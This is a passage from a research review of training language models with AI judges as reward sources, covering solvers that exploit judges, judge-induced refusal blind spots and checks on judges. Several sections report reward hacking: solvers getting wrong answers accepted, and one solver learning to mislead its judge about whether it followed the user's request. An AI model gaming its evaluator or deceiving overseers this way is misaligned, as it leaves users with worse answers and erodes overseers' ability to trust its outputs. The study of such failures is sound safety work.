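| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% to 47% | 37% | +2.6 | 33% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3B | 0.76 | 45% to 91% | 83% | −2.1 | 11% |
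| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 0.84 | 28% to 76% | 67% | +3.2 | 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% to 99% | 99% | −3.8 | 2% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% to 89% | 85% | −1.8 | 21% |
| 1.5B (61%) | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 55% to 99% | 98% | +0.3 | 47% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% to 98% | 97% | +3.7 | 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 36% to 78% | 65% | +3.0 | 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 22% to 54% | 41% | +3.4 | 61% |
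| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 0.70 | 54% to 91% | 80% | −0.5 | 44% |

The judge's acceptance rate for held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. With the 3B Qwen judge and the smaller solver, for instance, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

The largest gain in held-out accuracy for any pairing was 3.7 points. That is about one standard error on a test of 200 problems, and it is the highest of more than 20 checks, so it could easily be chance, though small real gains remain possible. With the weaker judges, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 33% to 2%.

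The 7B Qwen judge, the most skilled in the study, accepted an answer with an ordinary addition mistake. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The solver correctly found that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Claude Opus 5.5, which ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, read 220 accepted answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. The first mistake was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 of them and an arithmetic error in 54. In nearly every pairing, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the solver wasn't getting wrong answers accepted by making them longer.

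### Telling exploitation from a weak training recipe

To test whether the judges caused the flat accuracy, Wang repeated the training with true rewards and tested the solvers on 500 held-out problems. The 1.5B solver gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), and the 0.5B solver gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9).

The same training can raise the larger solver's accuracy when the rewards are right. The smaller solver made no clear gain even with true rewards, so its flat accuracy can't be blamed on the judges. Weak judges can explain its steep falls, however, since its accuracy stayed at about 32% with true rewards.

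The control is least conclusive for the strongest judge. On the 200-problem test, the 1.5B solver's best gain was 5.5 points with true rewards and 3.4 with the 7B Qwen judge, a difference well within the margin of error. Each solver also had only two runs with true rewards.

Accuracy on the answers written during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, for example from 51% to 74% for the 1.5B solver with the 3B Qwen judge. This does not necessarily show that the solvers were learning, because they picked their words partly at random during training but always picked the most probable word in the held-out test.

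Suppose a solver's most probable answer to a problem is right, but it writes that answer only 60% of the time. Training might raise this to 95%, a gain of 35 points in training accuracy on this problem, but the problem would count as solved on the held-out test both before and after. Researchers call this sharpening, because the solver's answers concentrate on those that were already most probable.

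To check for sharpening, Wang tested solvers from step 50 on the same held-out problems, both with words picked at random and with the most probable word always picked. With the 3B Qwen judge, the 1.5B solver gained 23 points under random picking and 3.5 when it always picked the most probable word. The 0.5B solver gained 13 points and 0.4. Two other pairings showed the same pattern, so most of the apparent learning in all four pairings was sharpening.

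Sharpening also appeared at step 50 with true rewards, so it isn't a sign of exploitation. It can be useful if the solver will later answer with some randomness. But a developer who watches only accuracy during training could mistake more consistent answers for greater problem-solving ability.

### The judge's skill or its lead over the solver

Wang's study responds to a claim by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the solver). If exploitation depends on the judge's lead over the solver, a developer needs a better judge each time the solver improves. A good judge could remain useful for longer if its own skill matters more.

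Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. With ground-truth rewards, the model's accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

The judge itself solved only 66.7% of the held-out problems, so the solver at its peak was better than its judge. This did not happen in any of the experiments with outside judges described earlier. So a judge can help a solver past the judge's own level, at least when the solver has more potential. But as in Yi and colleagues' regression model, it was only possible to tell when to stop training by checking against the true answers.

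Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The solver then exploited the judge faster. This result fits both explanations, because weakening a judge lowers its skill and its lead over the solver at the same time.

To separate the two, Wang compared pairings in which the judge with the larger lead was the less skilled one. If s is the judge's skill and a is the solver's accuracy before training, the lead is:

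lead = ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(a/(1 − a))

For the 3B Qwen judge and the 0.5B solver, s is 0.844 and a is 0.33, which gives a lead of 2.40. The table shows the two comparisons Wang chose before running the 3B judge.

| Comparison | Solver and Qwen judge | Judge's lead | Steps until depth reached 50% | Depth in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B solver, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
| First | 1.5B solver, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |
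| Second | 0.5B solver, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| Second | 1.5B solver, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |

In both comparisons, exploitation came sooner and went deeper in the first row, where the judge had the larger lead. This suggests that the judge's own skill, rather than the size of its lead, explains the difference.

The results across all 12 pairings are less clear. Depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the judge's lead, where the interval included zero. However, the interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00, so these results don't establish that skill predicts depth better than the lead does. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

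Only a comparison across solvers can separate the two explanations, and Wang had just two solvers. Adding judges alone wouldn't help, because a is fixed for any one solver, so the most skilled judge always has the largest lead and both explanations predict the same ranking. The pairings also share judges and solvers, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

The study also hardly tests the situation Kenton and colleagues describe. Only the 0.6B judge was smaller than its solver, and the two solved about equally many problems (58.5% and 61%). This pairing showed no sign that a smaller lead sped up exploitation, but the judge came from a different model generation, and depth in the comparison run was already 97%. Kenton and colleagues could still be right about judges that are much weaker than their solvers.

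### Judges that reason before scoring

The judges in Wang's study answered with one word. A judge that reasons first might catch more mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, such as essays, that have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model, in place of an answer key and call it the gold-standard judge.

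This gold judge scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Some of these models gave a score immediately. Others first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The trained judges supplied the rewards for three solvers with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

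With judges that didn't reason, most solvers eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, but the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. This happened with every size of judge, though larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which developers often use to limit exploitation, didn't prevent the fall.

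With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly until about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then faster. For each judge, the table gives its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect, and the gold judge's scores for the solvers it trained.

| Judge | Agreement before solver training | Gold judge's scores at the end |
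|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict how well it would resist exploitation. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than either 14B judge did, but training with it led to far higher gold scores. Judges that had learned to reason without the gold judge's examples still led to the same kind of exploitation. Among 8B judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning, those that reasoned longer led to higher gold scores.

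The high scores didn't mean the responses were good. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama solver, they found it had learned to mislead the judge about whether it had done what the user asked. The gold judge already had instructions to give such responses very low marks, and several rewordings of them aimed at this behaviour didn't help.

The same solver also scored well with a judge that wasn't used in its training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of general requests, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of a fixed competitor. The solver, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a solver trained with a judge that compared pairs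 of responses scored 86.2% on them. The two Qwen solvers trained with reasoning judges didn't do as well on the benchmark, so training with a strong judge doesn't always produce such effective deception.

One possible explanation is that a smaller judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learns the gold judge's mistakes. Responses that fool the smaller judge would then fool the gold judge too, whereas responses that exploit a cruder judge's own mistakes would not. Liu, Yu and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled.

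### What extra judge strength buys

In Wang's experiments, a stronger judge delayed exploitation. With the 0.5B solver, exploitation depth reached 50% after about 19 steps with the 1.5B Qwen judge, 26 with the 3B judge and an estimated 192 with the 7B judge. Exploitation was also less deep with the larger judge in all three model families, although the evidence for the OLMo models was borderline. A delay is valuable if the solver genuinely improves in the meantime, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. In Wang's experiments, the 7B judge kept accuracy from falling but didn't measurably raise it.

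A judge's size is a poor guide for choosing between model families. Against the same solver, depth was 37% with the 7B Qwen judge, 67% with the 8B Llama judge and 85% with the 7B OLMo judge. The judge's measured skill on the solver's own answers was a better guide. Ranking judges by this skill gave the correct order for the three that Wang had held back for a blind test, although a random order would be right one time in six.

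Training a judge can raise its measured accuracy but make it less useful for training a solver. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied judges with an easier job, deciding whether an answer matched a known correct one. Adding a ready-made 1.5-billion-parameter judge to a rule-based checker raised the solver's best average on six math benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, because the judge recognised correct answers in formats that the rules missed. The researchers then trained the judge further, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the solver learned to exploit it and reached only 55.6%.

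A developer can also make a judge of the same strength harder to exploit. Kenton and colleagues trained their solver to also criticise each solution before the judge gave its verdict. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the result with true rewards, and no longer fell afterwards. But this method, known as debate, can create a new way to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit the length of its responses.

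A second strong judge can catch a solver that has exploited a mistake peculiar to the first judge, as when gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to solvers trained with judges that didn't reason. But it doesn't help if both judges make the same mistake. Zhou found that even a panel of judges from three model families unanimously accepted more than half of an exploiting solver's wrong answers.

More training against a strong judge can make this failure more likely, because training favours answers that look right to a capable reader. A small labelled sample can reveal exploitation on problems with known answers, but essays have no answer key, and Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered the deception only by reading the responses themselves.

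## Judge errors that pass into the model unnoticed

A solver that exploits its judge moves towards wrong answers that the judge accepts. A judge can also do damage by rejecting right answers. If many of the rejected answers are of one kind, the solver learns to stop giving them, and its overall scores may not show the loss.

### Twelve verdicts about capital cities

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two solvers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or write "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earned more on average than "I don't know" only when the solver was right more than half the time. Yue and Vance completed 814 GRPO runs with different sources of reward. A typical run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

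One judge, based on Qwen3.5-9B, returned the probability that an answer was right. When it accepted everything it rated above 0.5, it let through many wrong answers, and the solvers learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained solver's answers. For the Llama solver, that threshold was 0.98, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had rated 0.96.

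The training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. The Llama solver answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested the solver on 270 former states and 65 present-day states that were not in the training questions. Before training, it gave the right capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day states. After training, it wrote "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the solver gave the right capital for 94% of the states it had refused, so training hadn't erased the capitals.

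Under GRPO, rejecting an answer teaches the solver to refuse. Suppose the solver writes "Rome" six times and "I don't know" twice. If the judge accepts "Rome", each "Rome" gets an advantage of +0.58 and each "I don't know" gets −1.73. If the judge rejects "Rome", the signs reverse, and each "I don't know" gets +1.73. After several such rejections, the solver refuses similar questions too.

To confirm that these few verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied a strict Mistral judge's rejections and manually changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. The table shows how many capitals of former states each solver had known but then refused to give, averaged over two runs.

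| Right training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama solver | Qwen solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Some refusals remain in the top row because a strict grader makes the solver refuse more questions of every kind. This effect was clearer with a lenient grader that rejected the same answers as the Qwen judge. The judge's threshold was set so that it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The Llama solver refused 5% of the questions about capitals when this grader accepted all twelve training answers, and 90% when it rejected all twelve.

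A solver can also become more biased against one kind of question than its judge is. A judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of the Llama solver's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. Solvers trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

### A loss that overall scores miss

Accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the problem, because the strict judges had changed which questions the solvers abstained on but not how many. Yue and Vance compared the judges with graders that rejected right answers at random, choosing runs in which the solvers abstained equally often. Out of 100 new questions, solvers trained with the judges abstained on 25.5 that they could have answered, and solvers trained with random rejections abstained on 26.6.

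The loss was even harder to notice with the lenient grader. Solvers that lost 90% of the capitals wrote "I don't know" to 6% of ordinary test questions, compared with 8% for solvers that kept them.

A similar loss affected questions of the form "In what country is X?" Yue and Vance tested the Llama solvers on new questions of this kind that the untrained model had almost always answered correctly. Solvers trained with the strict judges refused 83% of these questions, compared with 42% for solvers trained with random rejections and 3% for solvers trained with the answer key.

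The size of the loss depends on the judge and its threshold. When four judges each accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the Llama solver lost 42%, 38%, 7% and 3% of the former-state capitals. Even with the same Qwen judge, the loss ranged from 10% to 68% across runs. A developer who checks one run and finds no blind spot can't assume the next run will have none.

### How much a better grader's knowledge helps

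Yue and Vance found that a judge's errors about a kind of question spread to new questions, but knowledge of individual answers hardly did. They trained solvers with an answer key, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a much stronger judge, and with the Qwen judge after showing it the correct answers. For comparison, they also trained solvers on the solvers' own vote.

For that vote, the untrained solver answered each training question 32 times. If at least 20 attempts gave the same answer, that answer became the voted label. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows how many answers changed per 100 new questions.

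| Source of reward | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Judge shown the correct answer | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Solver's own vote | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The vote contains no outside knowledge, so its row shows how much answers change through training alone. Compared with the vote, the better graders improved the balance by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 answers per 100 questions. They also did little to help the solver choose which questions to refuse. The untrained solver earned about as much reward by abstaining on the questions where its 32 answers agreed least.

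Training on the vote earned almost the same reward as training on the answer key. Across six combinations of solver and question set, it scored 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher. The solvers also kept answering most questions about the capitals of former states, with Qwen refusing 9% and Llama 11%. The voted labels could not deteriorate as they did in R-Zero, because they came from the untrained solver and the questions did not get harder.

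Part of this close result comes from a weak answer key. On one of the three question sets, NQ-open, the key compared answers with short reference texts and rejected 37% to 39% of right answers. The solvers trained on it refused most or all questions. Without that set, the vote scored an average of 1.2 points below the key.

The vote also needs some checking against true answers. On another set, TriviaQA, the Qwen solver was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its answers agreed, they were right only 47% of the time, and training on the vote scored 3.4 points lower than training on the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer would need labelled questions to find the right number.

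The stronger graders still had advantages over the vote. On average, Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher and the judge shown the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher. Solvers trained with either one almost never refused to name a capital they knew. The Qwen judge no longer prevented these refusals when Yue and Vance made it as strict as the judges without correct answers.

The one-in-a-hundred result probably does not extend to reasoning tasks, because a method that works on one math problem can work on many others. Learning the capital of Yugoslavia, by contrast, does not help a solver find the capital of Austria-Hungary. In Wang's experiments on grade-school math, true rewards raised the larger solver's held-out accuracy by 5.4 points.

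Blind spots could also appear in other settings, because they only require a judge to reject a recognisable kind of answer more often than others. In this experiment, however, the solver could easily answer "I don't know" instead. A solver without that option might replace the rejected answers with wrong ones, but Yue and Vance did not test this. They considered training a solver on open-ended requests, but decided against it because the judges' wrong rejections weren't concentrated in any category. Blind spots spread more weakly to three smaller solvers.

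### Gains that stay on the training questions

A judge that works well on one set of tasks can fail on another without any warning during training. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, studied models that answer questions about images. For each question, the model being trained wrote four answers, and a Gemini model scored them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

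On MathVista, a set of math questions with images, Lin trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the 500 training questions and from 65.0% to 73.0% on 300 held-out questions. This is good evidence that the judge helped on that task, though it comes from a single pairing of model and judge.

Lin then applied the method to MMMU, a set of expert-level questions with images, covering 30 subjects. Lin trained three Qwen solvers, ranging from 4 to 8 billion parameters, with each of two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the six pairings, in percentage points.

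| Preferences used for training | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's scores | +3.52 | −1.42 |
| True answers | +6.67 | +0.80 |
| Gemini's scores, confident choices only | +5.87 | +0.98 |

Lin calls the pattern in the top row silent negative transfer. The solver improves on its training questions, so the run looks successful, but the solver does no better on new questions.

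The evidence that the solvers got worse is weak. Accuracy on the held-out set fell in four pairings but rose in the other two, and with only 200 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A repeat on ScienceQA, another set of questions with images, gave a similar result, with a gain of 5.1 points in training and a fall of 1.2 on held-out questions. It is safer to conclude that the training gains did not carry over to held-out questions.

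The judge was only partly responsible. True preferences added just 0.80 points on held-out MMMU questions, so a perfect judge would not have produced a large gain. Replacing Gemini's preferences with true ones improved the held-out result by 2.22 points, much less than the gap between training and held-out questions.

That gap may exist partly because solvers memorise answers. In an experiment by Yue and Vance, a grader rewarded 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary calculation that no solver could learn to predict. After training, the grader rewarded 83% to 85% of the solver's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

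### Separating the judge's errors from poor transfer

A training update moves the solver's weights in a particular direction. Lin compares three such directions:

- g_V, the update from the judge's preferences
- g_P, the update that true preferences on the training questions would give
- g_Q, the update that true preferences on the held-out questions would give

Two cosines measure how closely they agree:

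F = cos(g_V, g_P)

T = cos(g_P, g_Q)

A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means they partly oppose each other. F is low when the judge's errors lead the solver away from what it should learn. T is low when the right lesson from the training questions does not help on new ones. A better judge can raise F but not T.

Lin proves that the judge's update must point at least partly towards held-out improvement if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees:

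arccos F + arccos T < 90°

| Task and pairing | F | T | Sum of angles | Cosine of g_V and g_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, 4B solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.78 | 79° | +0.61 |
| MMMU, 8B solver and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.31 | 140° | −0.13 |
| The same MMMU pairing, confident choices only | 0.66 | 0.31 | 121° | +0.22 |

Both F and T were lower on MMMU, so the judge made more damaging errors there and training on the questions helped less elsewhere. The last row shows that an update can still help when the angles add up to more than 90 degrees, although the proof doesn't guarantee it.

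These measurements describe the start of training. They also require true answers for both sets of questions, so they can explain a failure but can't replace labelled data.

The most damaging pairs rank a wrong answer above a right one. At the start of DPO training, a reversed pair produces exactly the opposite update from the correct pair. If one informative pair in ten is reversed at random, the reversed pairs cancel some of the useful updates, and the average update keeps its direction but has 80% of its strength. Systematic reversals can also change its direction, so the judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how much harm its errors will do.

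### Keeping only confident choices

Lin's fix is to train on a pair only if the judge scores the preferred answer at least 0.9. With the 4-billion-parameter solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reduced the number of MMMU pairs from 230 to 121. The preferred answer was right in 64% of the remaining pairs, up from 41%, and the share of reversed pairs fell from 12.0% to 4.6%.

Choosing pairs by the difference between the two scores works less well than choosing them by the preferred answer's score. A pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.60 has a smaller gap than a pair with scores of 0.60 and 0.05, but its preferred answer is more likely to be right. In a larger set of pairs from the same pairing, keeping the 40% with the highest-scoring preferred answers raised the share of preferred answers that were right from 52% to 87%. Keeping the 40% with the widest gaps lowered it to 47%.

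On held-out MMMU questions, the filtered runs beat the unfiltered ones in all six pairings. The pairings shared the same 200 test questions, so this is weaker evidence than six separate successes. Some of the benefit also came from the change in training questions. Over three runs with the 4-billion-parameter solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro, average held-out accuracy was as follows, with the untrained model at 51.4%:

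| Preferences | All pairs | Confident pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| True | 51.2% | 54.8% |

The filter helped even when the preferences came from true answers, so it must do more than remove the judge's mistakes. It may favour questions the solver learns more from.

The filter can't remove a wrong answer if the judge's confidence in it is high. It could also exclude a whole kind of question that the judge scores too low, such as the capitals of former states. The solver would then lose practice on those questions, but it wouldn't learn to refuse them as it did in Yue and Vance's experiment, because discarding a pair doesn't penalise either answer.

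### Grading beyond the judge's own ability

Moving from MathVista to MMMU changed the subject of the tasks. Making tasks harder can also make a judge less reliable, because a model often judges an answer by solving the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it can answer the question.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied this with 15 models, using each one as both solver and judge. They tested the models on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The judges had no access to the correct answers.

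As problems got harder, the judges rejected more of the right answers, but their ability to spot wrong answers showed no clear trend. The judges tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer, so a mistake in that solution could lead them to reject a right answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of right answers involved such a mistake.

Yue and Vance's strict Qwen judge rejected many right answers because of its high threshold, not because it lacked knowledge. It could itself answer 67% to 81% of the TriviaQA questions on which it rejected right answers, compared with 93% to 96% of those on which it accepted them.

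A more capable solver's wrong answers are harder to spot, as Song and colleagues had suggested. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weaker solvers often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a stronger solver may miss one case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

As the solver improves, the judge accepts a larger share of its wrong answers, so selection does less to keep errors out of training. Suppose half of the solver's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, about 74% of the accepted answers are right. If the same judge rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, that share falls to 52%, barely better than the 50% without selection.

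A stronger judge doesn't always solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as judges of mathematics. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the hardest and easiest problems and with the strongest solvers, where neither judge improved accuracy by more than about 10 points. On problems of medium difficulty, better problem-solvers were steadily better judges. Newer models can solve more of these problems, so they should remain useful as judges on harder ones, but they may still struggle to judge problems they can't solve.

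Without an exact checker, the two remedies for a plateau therefore work against each other. Harder tasks can exceed what the judge can solve, and as the solver improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find. A developer who raises the difficulty may need a stronger judge just to keep the verdicts as reliable as before.

### Judges that share the same mistakes

As with judge exploitation, combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges wrongly rejects a right answer 20% of the time. A majority will reject it about 6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

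Yue and Vance found that their judges shared many mistakes despite coming from different developers. When one of four strict judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. If the judges had erred independently at the same individual rejection rates, this would have happened only about 44% to 64% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. Solvers trained on that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

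Stronger models may be more likely to share mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of different models are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance, so a useful measure has to subtract this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

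If those two models were right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every option. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges, scores still correlated with similarity after the researchers accounted for accuracy, with coefficients of 0.35 to 0.65.

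A strong judge that resembles the solver may therefore accept the mistakes the solver most needs to correct. Goel and colleagues found a related effect when they trained stronger models on weaker models' labels. Across 12 pairs, the stronger model gained more when the two were less alike. The weaker models supplied labels rather than verdicts on the solver's answers, but the result still supports testing judges from different model families and measuring how much their mistakes overlap.

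### Checks on a judge in use

These studies support three checks, all of which use information that does not come from the judge's scores during training.

The most important safeguard is to measure held-out accuracy on a sealed sample of questions used neither to train the model nor to choose the judge. In Lin's experiment, accuracy on the training questions was misleading even though it was measured against true answers. The sample also has to be large enough. Lin's 200 questions gave a standard error of 3.5 points, and reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,500 questions.

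A developer can estimate a model's accuracy with fewer labels by having a judge score many answers and using a small labelled sample to correct the judge's average error. If the judge accepts 70% of all the answers but its acceptance rate on the labelled ones is 12 points too high, the corrected estimate is 58%. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, such methods can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

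Results should also be broken down by question type. The twelve former-state answers came from only 1.6% of the training questions, so even if the judge rejected all of them, its overall accuracy would hardly change. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can be biased when a judge's accuracy varies across the test set, and offers a correction that can use a separate error rate for each group.

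Yue and Vance recommend making this breakdown both before and after training. Before training, the developer has the judge score answers that the solver gives almost every time, then counts the rejections in each group. About 90% of such answers in their experiment were right, so the counts give an early warning without any labels. After training, the developer counts how often the solver refuses questions of each kind.

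The groups have to be narrow enough to reveal the problem. The judges rejected only 18% of the Llama solver's most consistent right answers about capitals, the lowest rate of any group, because most of those questions were about familiar countries. The group also included the questions about former states, so its low overall rate hid the problem there. Comparing individual rejected answers can suggest which groups to divide further.

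Finally, a developer should retest the judge whenever the tasks change. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Lin's 4-billion-parameter solver gained 8.0 points on held-out MathVista questions but lost 0.8 points on MMMU with the same method. In a loop with a challenger, the tasks change in every iteration, so the labelled sample should include some of the newest and hardest ones. The developer should also retest the judge on the solver's latest answers, even if the tasks stay the same.
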